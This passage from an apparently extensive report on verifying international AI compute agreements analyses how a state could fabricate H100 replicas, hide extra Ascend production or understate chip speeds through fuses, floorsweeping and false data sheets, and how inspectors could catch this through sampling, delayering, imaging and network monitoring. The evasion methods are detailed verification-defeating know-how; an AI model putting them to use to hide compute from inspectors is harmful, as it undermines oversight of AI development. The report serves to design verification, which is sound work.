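In the middle case, 10,000 replicas would take 0.8 per cent of a month's capacity if SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month, and 2.5 per cent if it can process 20,000. Even in the pessimistic case, they would take at most 11 per cent, at the lower capacity. A million replicas would be a national project, occupying all of SMIC's 7-nanometre-class lines for 25 days to two and a half months in the middle case and four to eleven months in the pessimistic one. If a fifth of the packages failed in assembly, all these figures would rise by a quarter.

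The formula underestimates the yield of a chip with spare parts, such as the 12 idle multiprocessors of an SXM5 module. If multiprocessors cover 60 per cent of each replica die, only defects in the other 200 square millimetres would ruin it, except in rare cases where too many multiprocessors are bad. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the yield would rise from 37 to 67 per cent, and 10,000 replicas would need about 270 wafers. At 0.5 defects, they would need about 490, the same as in the middle case without spares.

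Replicas that look more like an H100 with its cooler removed would need more wafers. The closest match for the PCIe version is a single die at the reticle limit, which would have no spare multiprocessors to make up for defects. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, only about 11 dies per wafer would work, so 10,000 replicas would need roughly 940 wafers.

Stacked replicas would need the most wafers. If each layer measured 640 square millimetres, 84 dies would fit on a wafer and 28 per cent would work. If whole wafers were bonded, as in Huawei's method, about 8 per cent of the pairs would have two good dies. Without spares, 10,000 stacked replicas would take about 3,100 wafers, even if the bonding never failed. A factory that tested the dies first and bonded only the good ones would need about 860.

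Even 3,100 wafers is only 5 per cent of a month's capacity in the high case and 15 per cent in the low case. For a batch of this size, the wafers would cost far less than designing the chip, making the masks and correcting the first versions.

### The queue for SMIC's wafers

SMIC has no spare capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call its limited capacity a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design ability. Huawei is the largest of the 15 chipmakers seeking that capacity. According to Tom's Hardware, Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, shipped 265,000 accelerators in 2025, and Cambricon and Kunlunxin shipped about 116,000 each.

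SMIC used 93.7 per cent of its total capacity, across all its processes, in the second quarter of 2026, and it is raising its prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told reporters in November that the industry expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, in the state-owned newspaper Global Times).

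A commercial customer in this market might wait a long time for 490 wafers, but the Chinese government could order SMIC to make them. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is already following a much bigger government order by licensing N+2 and N+3, its most valuable processes, to its competitor Hua Hong.

The licences will also give the state a second place to make replicas. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* says Hua Hong can reportedly make 7-nanometre-class chips and may reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. At 3,000 a month, the 490 wafers would take up five days' worth of its production, so inspectors who watched only SMIC could miss the whole batch. Huawei is also building its own factories, and Patel and colleagues cite reports that these could together produce more than SMIC in 2026.

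### Ascends forgone

Every wafer that SMIC used for replicas would be unavailable for other chips, most obviously Ascends. About 143 Ascend 950 dies fit on a wafer. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 45 per cent of them work, which is enough for 32 accelerators. The same wafer would yield 20 replicas, so each replica would displace about 1.6 Ascend 950s. That figure would be 1.4 at 0.1 defects per square centimetre and 2.1 at 0.5, because defects reduce the yield of the replica's larger die more. A stacked replica made by bonding whole wafers would displace about ten.

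Huawei would have to give up about 16,000 Ascends to make 10,000 replicas with two dies side by side. That is 1.5 per cent of the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026. Making a million replicas would mean giving up 1.6 million Ascends, more than Huawei's entire estimated output for the year.

This assumes that the supply of wafers limits Huawei's production. If the supply of HBM is the limit, as Epoch AI thinks, using spare wafers for replicas might not reduce Ascend production, but each replica's five HBM stacks would use the memory of one and a quarter 950DTs, which have four stacks each. Either way, the state would lose between one and two Ascends for each of the simpler replicas. It could easily accept that loss for a few thousand devices.

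### Why matching an H100 is harder than making an Ascend

Huawei has already demonstrated many of the abilities a replica project would need. It has designed accelerators with large dies, made them work with several kinds of memory, and written their firmware and drivers. Its partners have packaged hundreds of thousands of them. Another Chinese company, MetaX, says it began mass-producing its C600 accelerator in May 2026 using an entirely domestic manufacturing process (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, Global Times).

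Huawei also has some experience of imitation. Patel and colleagues say that it bought foreign chipmaking machines partly to reverse engineer them. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 950, unlike earlier Ascends, supports the way of organising calculations that Nvidia's CUDA software is based on. That should make Nvidia programs easier to adapt, although it doesn't let the chip run them unchanged.

But Huawei succeeded with the Ascend partly by changing its designs to suit what its suppliers could make. As TSMC's dies ran out, it made the dies smaller. When HBM was scarce, it designed a version that used slower memory. Its chips are slower than Nvidia's, so it connects more of them. The designers of a replica couldn't make any of these compromises, because Nvidia fixed the size, memory and speed of the H100 in 2022. If an Ascend misses its planned clock speed, Huawei can list a lower speed on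 the data sheet, but a replica that missed the H100's speed would fail a timing test.

A replica's designers would have to get almost 60 per cent more speed per square millimetre than Huawei does from the same SMIC process. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion FP8 operations a second with about 800 square millimetres of compute dies, or 1.25 trillion per square millimetre. A replica would have to perform 1,979 trillion with about 1,000 square millimetres, or nearly 2 trillion per square millimetre.

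The comparison is rough, because Huawei may have chosen a low clock speed to save power or used some of the area for other functions. But it may also favour Huawei too much. A purported photograph of the 950 appears to show separate dies for external connections, while the replica's 1,000 square millimetres must include these circuits.

Huawei has had trouble even with its own chips. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. The main problem was probably immature software rather than faulty silicon. Still, Huawei's engineers had all the design files for the Ascend and could change anything they liked, while a team imitating the H100 would have to make Nvidia's unmodified software work on a new chip.

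A replica project, however, doesn't need to be profitable. The state could throw away nine dies out of ten, select the fastest of the rest and spend several times Nvidia's price on each device. That would make up for poor yield and some variation in speed, but not for a circuit that gives wrong answers or a design that is too slow on every die. A shortage of factory capacity is therefore a poor reason to doubt that China could make 10,000 replicas. A better reason is that neither Huawei nor SMIC has publicly shown that it can reproduce another company's accelerator exactly.

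### Other states with chip factories

Few other states could attempt a functional replica of the H100. The table lists the most advanced process in each state, including those at foreign-owned factories.

| State | Most advanced domestic process in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC's 2-nanometre process |
| South Korea | Samsung's 2-nanometre process |
| United States | Intel's 18A, a competitor to the 2-nanometre processes |
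| China | SMIC's N+3, between the 7- and 5-nanometre generations |
| Japan | About 12 nanometres in volume production, with a 2-nanometre process in development |
| Russia | About 90 nanometres, with 65 in development |

Taiwan, South Korea and the United States all have EUV machines and processes denser than the one Nvidia used for the H100, so a redesigned die would fit within the reticle limit. South Korea also makes the memory. The United States has a 4-nanometre-class TSMC factory in Arizona that already makes chips for Nvidia.

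Japan's high-volume chip factories are well behind SMIC's, but that could change quickly if the government-backed company Rapidus succeeds. Rapidus made its first 2-nanometre test transistors in 2025 and plans mass production for 2027. Japan also supplies many of the machines and materials that other countries' chip factories use.

Russia is much further behind. Its 90-nanometre process fits roughly 1.5 million transistors into a square millimetre, so the 80 billion in an H100 would cover about 53,000 square millimetres, three-quarters of a standard wafer. Russia could make shells, but it would have to get the dies for a functional replica from another country, most likely China.

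## When the state already makes the declared chip

Most of the obstacles to making a replica come from copying a foreign product. China would avoid them if it declared Huawei's Ascends, as would the United States if it declared chips designed by American companies and made in the United States. Either state could order more of the same chip from the same factory. Because the extra chips would be genuine, laboratory tests couldn't identify them as fakes, and inspectors would have to look for undeclared chips or undisclosed capabilities.

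### What home production makes easy

Huawei already has the Ascend's design files, and SMIC has masks made from them, so nobody has to delayer a chip or work out what its gates do. Engineers could alter the chip by editing the readable description of its circuits, then run Huawei's own tests on the result.

The manufacturing process is also no longer an obstacle. A new die from the same masks and production line has the right size, wiring and materials, so it would differ from a reference chip only by ordinary variation between batches. Ascends with TSMC dies are an exception, because SMIC can't make more of those dies. A 910C with an SMIC die would look different in a laboratory from one with a TSMC die, but both would be genuine, so inspectors would need reference chips of each kind.

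Packaging plants can use the same parts and methods for the extra chips, but they still need memory for them. Nvidia's accelerators depend heavily on South Korean memory, so if the United States secretly made extra chips, it would have to explain the extra memory stacks to a foreign supplier. The Arizona factory that makes chips for Nvidia belongs to TSMC, which would have to cooperate or fail to notice. The Ascend 950's suppliers are mostly Chinese, so fewer foreigners could notice extra production.

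Huawei could also certify any number of chips for attestation and sign any firmware. The American government would need Nvidia's cooperation, or a legal power to compel it, to do the same. Baker and colleagues suggest revoking keys that the designer could misuse. They also propose that the inspector and the inspected state jointly work out the expected firmware measurements by simulating a correct start-up on hardware that protects both sides' secrets. But firmware helps measure itself, so a malicious version could report the measurements of legitimate firmware. Baker and colleagues therefore think inspectors may have to delayer and scan the memory that holds the first start-up code.

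Performance tests would find nothing wrong with an extra chip, because it has the same circuits as the declared ones.

### Counting chips at the factory

An extra chip, like a functional replica, is safer at a hidden site than in an inspected hall, so inspectors might never see it. They would have to infer its existence from production records.

Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors can establish how many chips exist at the start by checking the state's declaration or by monitoring the fabrication plants. A declaration is easier to falsify for domestic chips than for imported ones, because no foreign seller has a record of the sale. Monitoring the plants is better, but counting wafers isn't enough, because the number of working chips also depends on the yield.

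Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, each wafer provides enough dies for 32 accelerators, so Huawei would need about 33,400 wafers. If the true figure were 0.1, each wafer would provide enough for 48, and the same wafers would make 1.6 million accelerators. By overstating its defect rate, the state could hide about 530,000 Ascends, which together have roughly the FP8 speed of 270,000 H100s. Inspectors would find it hard to disprove the overstated rate from outside, since both figures are plausible for SMIC.

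Inspectors could instead require the factory to account for every die, including the defective ones. A wafer holds about 143 Ascend 950 dies. If the factory declared 64 good dies per wafer, it would have to hand over 79 rejects, but at the better yield only about 47 would be defective. Over the year it would be more than a million rejects short. It could fill the gap with scrap from other wafers, but only if it also hid those wafers from the inspectors.

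An extra chip could even have a valid identity. If Huawei gave it the same serial number and key as a declared chip, it would pass an identity check by an inspector who found it in a lorry. The inspector would discover the duplicate only by checking that the declared chip was still in its rack.

### Different products from one die

Hiding a difference inside a declared chip is also easier for its maker. Chip companies routinely sell one die as several products with different capabilities, openly and lawfully.

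Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues explain in *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (2026) that manufacturers disable working blocks as well as defective ones where necessary, so that every die in a product offers the same resources. The industry calls this floorsweeping. At their example density of 0.15 defects per square centimetre, an H100 die would have about 1.2 defects on average. Nvidia disables 12 multiprocessors on every SXM5 module, so most of the disabled ones probably work. If defects fell independently, about 30 per cent of the dies would have no defects.

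| Version | Multiprocessors in use | Memory | Bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, SXM5 | 132 of 144 | 80 GB | 3.35 | 989 |
| H100, PCIe | 114 | 80 GB | About 2 | 756 |
| H200 | 132 | 141 GB | 4.8 | About 990 |
| H20 | About 78 | 96 GB | 4.0 | 148 |

All four use Nvidia's GH100 die. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by the American think tank IFP, confirms this for the H100 and H200. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps More Hopper AI GPUs For Chinese Market* reports it for the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. Green (2026), in *[PATCH 7/9] gpu/cuda*, a message to a software mailing list, matched device numbers from a public database with Nvidia's published driver code and listed all four under GH100.

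The export figures provide another check. American rules use a measure called performance density, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number and divided by the die's area. Wccftech gives 2.9 for the H20 and 19.4 for the H100. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its die should measure

296 × 8 / 2.9 ≈ 817 square millimetres.

The same calculation gives 816 for the H100. Both results match the GH100's 814 square millimetres, allowing for rounding.

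The H800 almost certainly uses this die too. It has the same number of multiprocessors as the H100, and *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes the two chips as similar apart from the reductions made for export rules. Nvidia also reused a die for China in the previous generation. *[PATCH 7/9] gpu/cuda* lists the A800, another version for China, under the A100's die.

Nvidia made these changes to fit specific US export rules. According to Fierce Electronics' *Nvidia skirts latest US export rules*, the company could sell the A800 and H800 in China under a provision on the speed of links between chips. When the US Department of Commerce removed the provision, Nvidia prepared the H20. So a designer can bring a chip under a legal limit without designing a new die, and the same techniques would let a dishonest state make a powerful chip look like a permitted one.

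The H20 also shows that a manufacturer can limit a chip by slowing the matrix arithmetic of its working multiprocessors, as well as by switching some multiprocessors off. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* puts the H20's core count at 59 per cent of the H100's, but its 16-bit matrix speed is 15 per cent of the H100's. Each remaining multiprocessor therefore does matrix arithmetic at about a quarter of the normal rate. If a state declared 10,000 chips with the H20's specifications but could secretly restore the full speed of the die, it would gain the equivalent of about 8,500 undeclared H100s.

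A genuine H100 leaves its sixth memory position unused. The H200 has six working memory stacks, according to IFP, so the state could also hide a working stack in that position on a chip declared as an H100.

### When the data sheet is false

An inspector who trusts Nvidia can compare a suspect H100 with Nvidia's specifications. But if a chip's designer is helping the inspected state cheat, the inspector has to verify the designer's specifications too. Baker and colleagues warn that false performance specifications would undermine compute accounting, because inspectors use a chip's speed to calculate how much work its owner could have done.

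A state would gain hidden computing capacity by understating its chips' speed. Suppose it declared 10,000 chips with the PCIe H100's 114 multiprocessors, but all 144 could run at the same clock speed. The extra 30 would make each chip 26 per cent faster, adding about 200 trillion 16-bit operations a second at peak. If training software reached 40 per cent of that peak, the hidden capacity of all 10,000 chips could complete 10^24 operations, the largest training run that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement allows, in about 15 days. The register of declared work would still match the declared capacity.

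Data sheets can also be wrong by accident. In February 2025, TechPowerUp reported that some of Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics cards had only 168 of the specified 176 render units, which help produce the final image. TechPowerUp's diagnostic program, GPU-Z, reads the actual number through Nvidia's driver, but without a driver it displays 176 from its own database. An inspector's program could make the same mistake and report the data sheet's figure as a measurement. A dishonest designer could also make its driver report a false number.

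Nvidia already has a way to make physically different dies look alike to software. Kuruppu and colleagues describe a patent for presenting each die's working multiprocessors in a standard set of groups, wherever the die's defects lie. They found signs of this in the H100, where programs could use all 132 multiprocessors singly or in pairs, but only 120 at once in groups of four or eight. Tests like these can reveal something about a chip's internal arrangement, but the researchers identified the multiprocessors by numbers that the chip supplied, so a dishonest designer could leave hidden multiprocessors out of the numbering.

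### Comparing the chip with known ones

Baker and colleagues offer two remedies for false specifications. The first is to compare new devices with known ones, which they say would approximately verify the specifications. For example, inspectors could run the same programs on an Ascend and on their own H100, and calculate the Ascend's speed from the difference.

The result depends heavily on the choice of program. In the one general test that Wccftech reports, the H20 was only 28 per cent slower than the H100, although its matrix units are 85 per cent slower. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) explains why the gap is smaller for some programs. At its peak FP8 speed, the H20 can perform about 74 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, while the H100 can perform about 590. If a program needs fewer than 74 operations per byte, memory speed limits it on both chips, and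 the H20 would run it slightly faster because its memory is faster.

Inspectors could solve this problem by testing each function separately, but the state could still leave hidden multiprocessors idle during inspections, as it could with an altered replica. Comparison therefore exposes exaggerated specifications well but often misses understated ones.

Comparing chips with reference chips works better against a change the state makes after the agreement begins. Chinese inspectors in the United States could bring H100s that Chinese companies bought years earlier, and any alteration to newer ones might show up as a difference. American inspectors in China would have fewer Ascends to choose from. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors pick random chips by their identifiers and check them for tampering, including soon after production.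 But comparison can't expose a feature that was in the design from the beginning, because the reference chips would have it too.

### Measuring the chip from its layout

The second remedy is for inspectors to delayer a sample, scan its circuits and work out how many operations the chip can perform per clock tick, without relying on what the chip does under test. They then measure the clock speed separately. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring it from the chip's electromagnetic emissions, a method they describe as precise.

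For the H100, the calculation is short. Each multiprocessor's matrix units can perform 4,096 16-bit operations per tick, so 132 of them running at 1.83 billion ticks a second give

132 × 4,096 × 1.83 billion ≈ 989 trillion operations a second,

which matches the data sheet. But the scan would show 144 multiprocessors, and Kuruppu and colleagues ran their H100s at up to 1.98 billion ticks a second. With those figures the result is 1,168 trillion, 18 per cent more than the SXM5 module's official speed and 54 per cent more than the PCIe card's. The power limit would usually prevent a chip from sustaining that speed, but a state could change the limit at a site with enough power and cooling.

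The layout therefore gives an upper bound on a chip's speed, which a speed test can't, but that bound is far too high for honestly declared chips. An inspector who delayered an H20 would find the circuits of an H100. If inspectors counted every circuit that might work, they would rate the H20 at nearly eight times its actual speed. To count only the active circuits, they would have to find the fuses that disable the others and establish that no firmware could override them. They would also have to trust that the chips they hadn't cut open had the same fuse settings. An agreement could ban idle circuits, but factories would then have to throw away most large dies, because a single defect would be enough to rule one out.

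A hidden difference could also affect what the chip reports, and counting multipliers wouldn't reveal that. Inspectors would need the design files as well as the scan. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking that the manufactured chip matches the claimed design from checking that the design has no hidden functions. When the factory and the designer cooperate, an altered chip can pass the first check because the claimed design contains the same alteration.

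Inspectors could try to reproduce the layout by running the design software again on the readable description. Baker and colleagues note that the software may not give the same result twice, and that running it on a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. The state would also have to show a rival its most valuable chip designs. Still, the second check would be much easier with a readable description than with a netlist recovered from silicon, and inspectors could concentrate on the parts that control monitoring and idle circuits.

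People inside the companies might reveal what the scans missed. A hardware manufacturing expert told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's masks, because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. A government could restrict that knowledge only by interfering with the factory's usual procedures. The government could avoid a mask change by building the hidden function into the first version of the chip, where only some of the designers might recognise it. Restoring multiprocessors that the manufacturer normally disables might also require no new masks, because it could be done by changing the fuse settings at the end of production.

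## How inspectors could detect replicas

Delayering destroys a chip, so inspectors can send only a sample of the declared chips to a laboratory. This is enough if the sample is random and the state can't influence it. The method works best when the state has swapped many chips, which is also what would matter most under an agreement. One cut through each sampled chip would expose any H100 replica that SMIC could make today. The method works much less well if the state controls the original factory and has altered only a few circuits.

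### From the rack to the laboratory

On arrival, the inspectors would stop all movement of chips in and out of the building. They would then pick positions in the hall at random, such as the sixth accelerator in a particular server. This is safer than picking serial numbers, because a state asked for a particular serial number could fetch the genuine chip from elsewhere. Each chip should also come from a different server, because if the state has filled whole servers with replicas, testing all eight accelerators in one server reveals little more than testing one.

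The inspectors would begin with tests that do no damage. They would check each chip's identity, run timed multiplications from their own computer and X-ray the package. They could test hundreds of chips this way and return them. Any chip that failed would go to a laboratory, along with a few chosen at random from those that passed. The inspectors would seal these chips in front of the state's representatives and accompany them to the laboratory.

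The laboratory would prepare reference chips of the same version in the same way and image them on the same microscope. Otherwise it could mistake a difference in polishing or microscope settings for a difference between the chips.

### Why the wrong process is easy to recognise

A factory makes the whole die with one process, so inspectors could identify that process from a cross-section taken almost anywhere. SMIC's N+3 process places transistor gates 57 nanometres apart, compared with about 51 for TSMC's 5-nanometre generation, which includes the process used for the H100. Over a row of a hundred gates, less than 6 micrometres long, the difference adds up to about 600 nanometres, which an electron microscope can easily measure. The fins, wires and insulation would differ too, so the state would have to match dozens of dimensions and materials at once.

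A small change in an otherwise identical die is far harder to find. If the altered circuits fit into a square 10 micrometres wide, a random cut across an H100 die has about one chance in 2,900 of crossing them, and even a cut that crossed them would probably look normal. The laboratory would have to image the whole die layer by layer, which would take a fast single-beam microscope about a year and a half. It would then have to find a few changed cells among billions.

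SMIC can't reproduce TSMC's process, so a Chinese replica of an H100 die would differ from the original everywhere, not just in one small change. Inspectors would need to search the whole die for a small change only where the state controls the factory that made the original, as China does for Ascend chips with SMIC dies.

### How many chips to take

Suppose replicas make up a share *f* of a large stock, and the inspectors draw *n* chips at random. Each chip is genuine with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of drawing at least one replica is

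1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If the state has replaced 10 per cent of the chips, a random sample of 29 has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^29) of including at least one replica. If it has replaced 1 per cent, the inspectors need to sample about 300 chips for the same chance.

| Share replaced | Stock in which this is 1,000 replicas | Sample for a 95% chance | Price of the sample | Sample if the test misses half of all replicas |
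|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 29 | $0.9 million | 59 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 299 | $9 million | 598 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 2,995 | $90 million | 5,990 |

The prices assume that the laboratory destroys every sampled chip and that an H100 costs $30,000. In each row, inspectors sample about 0.3 per cent of the declared chips, which gives them a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of a thousand replicas, however large the stock. The agreement could compensate the state for the destroyed chips. Laboratory time would probably be a tighter limit than money, at least in the last row.

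Inspectors could destroy fewer chips by combining the two kinds of test. If they ran the cheap tests on 300 chips, cut up 29 and found no replicas, they could be 95 per cent confident that crude replicas make up less than about 1 per cent of the stock, and that replicas good enough to pass the cheap tests make up less than about 10 per cent.

If a test recognises a replica only with probability *d*, the chance of detection becomes 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*. With 29 chips and a tenth of the stock replaced, a test that misses half of all replicas lowers that chance from 95 to 77 per cent. A bigger sample makes up for this if the misses are random, for example because dust covered part of an image. It doesn't help if the method can't detect a particular alteration at all, because the laboratory will then miss it in every chip. If inspectors think there is an even chance that their method can't detect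 the state's alteration, they can be at most 50 per cent sure of catching the state, even if they cut up thousands of chips.

Tests can also raise false alarms. If one genuine chip in a hundred failed the test, a sample of 299 from a stock with 1 per cent replicas would include about three genuine chips that failed and about three replicas. The inspectors would need a second, independent test before accusing anyone.

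### Swaps just before a visit

A state that knew inspectors were coming could bring genuine chips back from its hidden site. If it replaced nine-tenths of its replicas with genuine chips, the share of replicas would fall from 10 per cent to 1, and a sample of 29 would contain a replica only 25 per cent of the time. If the inspectors announced their sample and waited for delivery, the state would only have to replace any replicas among those 29 and would never be caught. The inspectors therefore have to seal the building before they draw the sample, and watch each chip from then on.

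Monitoring between visits would make it harder to swap large numbers of chips for replicas. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes continuous monitoring of who enters or leaves a data centre and which devices they handle. Frequent surprise visits would also make a swap less useful to the state, because chips it must keep ready to return can't do much work at the hidden site.

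Spreading the sample over many visits makes early detection less likely. If inspectors took 25 chips a month from a stock with 1 per cent replicas, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a replica within a year but only a 22 per cent chance in the first month. A thousand stolen H100s could finish a forbidden training run in about a month, so the first inspection should be the largest.

### Faster delayering

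The laboratory also has to finish in time. Baker and colleagues propose three ways of working in parallel:

- Technicians delayer a separate copy of the chip down to each layer, then image all the layers at once.
- They image the same layer on several chips at once, since they need several samples to remove noise anyway.
- They divide each layer among many electron beams, or perhaps cut the chip into vertical slices.

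One fast microscope per layer would cut the imaging time for an H100 to about 38 days. Baker and colleagues note that machines for making lithography masks already use 260,000 beams each. Those machines write patterns rather than record images, so they show only that engineers can control that many beams at once. These ways of speeding up imaging all need more equipment, and some destroy more chips. The laboratory could also save time by scanning only the most important parts, such as the circuits that hold keys.

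Imaging each layer on a different chip works well if the chips are all the same, but a random sample may contain only a few altered ones. Suppose a tenth of the stock has an alteration confined to one of fifteen layers, and the laboratory images one randomly chosen layer of each chip. It will see the alteration in only one in fifteen altered chips on average, so it needs to sample 448 chips for a 95 per cent chance of finding it, compared with 29 if it imaged every layer of each chip. Replicas made on the wrong process don't require the larger sample, because inspectors can identify them from any layer.

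### Experiments with hidden changes

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether microscope images can reveal small changes to a chip. The researchers had four chips that Moos had designed and had manufactured, along with their layout files. They couldn't alter finished chips, so a "red team" made ten changes to each layout file instead. Some changes replaced a logic cell with filler, so that the chip appeared to contain an added cell, and the others replaced one logic cell with another. A "blue team", which didn't know where the changes were, removed the silicon from the back of each chip, imaged the lowest layer and used software to compare every cell with the altered file.

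| Process | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Dirt caused many of the false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that a single hair or speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells at 28 nanometres. The researchers expect a clean room and a better microscope to help.

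The industry introduced the 90-nanometre generation in about 2003 and the 28-nanometre one in about 2010, twelve years before the H100, and none of these processes uses FinFETs. The chips were also tiny. Imaging 0.96 square millimetres of the 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours, and at that rate one layer of an H100 would take about three and a half years. If an H100 has five billion cells, which is only a rough guess, the same false-alarm rate would produce more than a million false alarms. Comparing several chips would remove most of those caused by dirt, but far too many would remain for people to check by hand.

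*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the images from Puschner and colleagues' study, averaging many pictures of each type of cell to remove noise. This method found all the original changes, including the three that the earlier study had missed, and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips.

But the red team had chosen its replacements at random, while a real cheat would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues found cells on all four processes that had different functions but looked identical or nearly identical in the images. The 28-nanometre process was the worst, with five pairs that their method could not tell apart. They conclude that this is mostly due to the cells themselves rather than poor image quality, so a sharper microscope alone might not solve it. Imaging that reveals doping could separate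 some of the pairs, but it would be expensive and difficult across a whole die. They did not examine whether electrical tests would expose such a swap.

Dorschel and colleagues also considered only an attacker who swaps one standard cell for another. They write that no practical defence is feasible against an attacker with unlimited control of the factory, and a government that runs the factory has nearly that much control. A designer who isn't cooperating with the state could at least avoid the lookalike cells in future chips.

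How much of the chip a state would have to change depends on its goal. Adding a fifth more multiprocessors would take up a large area that would be obvious in an image, although switching on spare ones would not change the layout. Falsifying an activity counter might take only a few cells. Imaging is therefore a good way to detect added computing circuits, but it is weak at detecting changes that falsify reports.

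### Trade secrets and reference chips

A government may refuse to let a rival cut up its best chips. This objection is weak for the H100, because Nvidia has sold it widely and any owner can already take one apart. Baker and colleagues add that thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the leading AI chip designs, which limits the harm of further disclosure. A new Ascend is more sensitive, since few foreigners have one. Inspectors could offer to make only a cross-section, which reveals the manufacturing process but very little of the circuit. A laboratory in a third country could also examine the chips and report only whether two of them match. Baker and colleagues think states would trust a third party more readily, but warn that it might be slower to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major power.

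The comparison depends on having genuine reference chips. Inspectors could buy reference H100s from several sellers outside the inspected state, ideally chips sold before negotiations began. The inspected state should be able to check these chips too, or it could claim that the inspectors had brought fakes.

Inspectors can also compare sampled chips with each other. If a tenth of the stock consists of replicas made with a different manufacturing process, a random sample of 29 has about a 95% chance of including both originals and replicas, and the state will have to explain the differences between them. This method fails if the state has replaced every chip, or if every chip left the factory with the same alteration.

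### When the images don't match

A mismatch doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because factories adjust their processes during production and polishing can damage a sample. Cankaya warns that a state can dismiss real evidence as a malfunction, while inspectors who treat every fault as a violation will soon destroy the agreement. The two sides therefore need to measure how often genuine chips cause false alarms and agree in advance on how to respond to an alarm.

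In the procedure Baker and colleagues outline, inspectors first ask the state to explain a suspicious result, then concentrate their checks on the site where it occurred. If one chip out of 29 looked wrong, for example, they could draw another 270 from the same hall. If doubts remained, they could ask for more intrusive access or, in an extreme case, demand that the state switch off some of its data centres during the investigation. The state might also face a partial penalty, so that it couldn't commit a large violation through a series of small ambiguous ones.

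### A cheat who has to stay hidden

Inspectors can deter a state even if their chance of detecting replicas is below 95 per cent. Cankaya applies a model from cryptography by Aumann and Lindell, in which an attacker wants to break the rules unnoticed and gives up if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain.

If the state would lose ten times as much by being caught as it hoped to gain, a detection chance above 10 per cent is enough to deter it. With 1 per cent of the stock replaced, inspectors could reach that chance by testing 11 chips. If the state expected to explain away half of all detections, they would need to test 23. A small sample with a clear procedure for disputes may therefore deter as well as a larger sample without one.

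The calculation depends on numbers that nobody knows. A government that believed AI would decide a war might accept a high risk of detection, and one that expected weak penalties would have little to fear from it. The state can also cut up some of its replicas, compare them with its own H100s and install the rest only if it finds no difference. But it can't be sure that its laboratory is as good as the inspectors', and one mistake on one sampled chip could expose the scheme.

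### Monitoring the building instead of the chip

Cankaya recommends giving up, for now, on accelerators that two rival states can both trust. Cankaya writes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) find that no single technique for checking chip manufacture gives sufficient protection, and they want to combine several.

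Cankaya's alternative monitors what enters and leaves a group of AI servers. Network taps on the cables calculate hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of the traffic. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the state keeps the traffic. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the state must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the state's own building. Each side's computers rerun the declared work, and a result leaves the room only if their outputs match. Both sides would still have to inspect the optical fibres that split the signals between them, but these fibres contain no circuits that could hide anything.

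The system is still a design. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to take weeks or months to install. It would need guards and sensors to stop the state from sending data out by radio or through the power lines.

Limiting hidden communication channels is a promising defense against an altered replica in a monitored hall. The chip could do secret work, but it would be hard to get the results out. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep hidden channels below kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, sending out a one-terabyte trained model would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry about 20 words of text a second, so a secret model inside the building could still send out short, valuable answers.

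Rerunning the work would also test the chips' arithmetic. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes software that reproduced the exact output of language models run on several types of Nvidia chip, without needing the same hardware. The inspector has to know the declared chip model, the software versions and how many requests the chip processed together. A replica that rounded differently from the declared chip would fail this check during its ordinary work, but the check would not detect other hidden features in a replica that rounded correctly.

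External monitoring still depends on knowing what the chips can do if the inspector wants to account for all their time. In one method that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspector calculates

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation),

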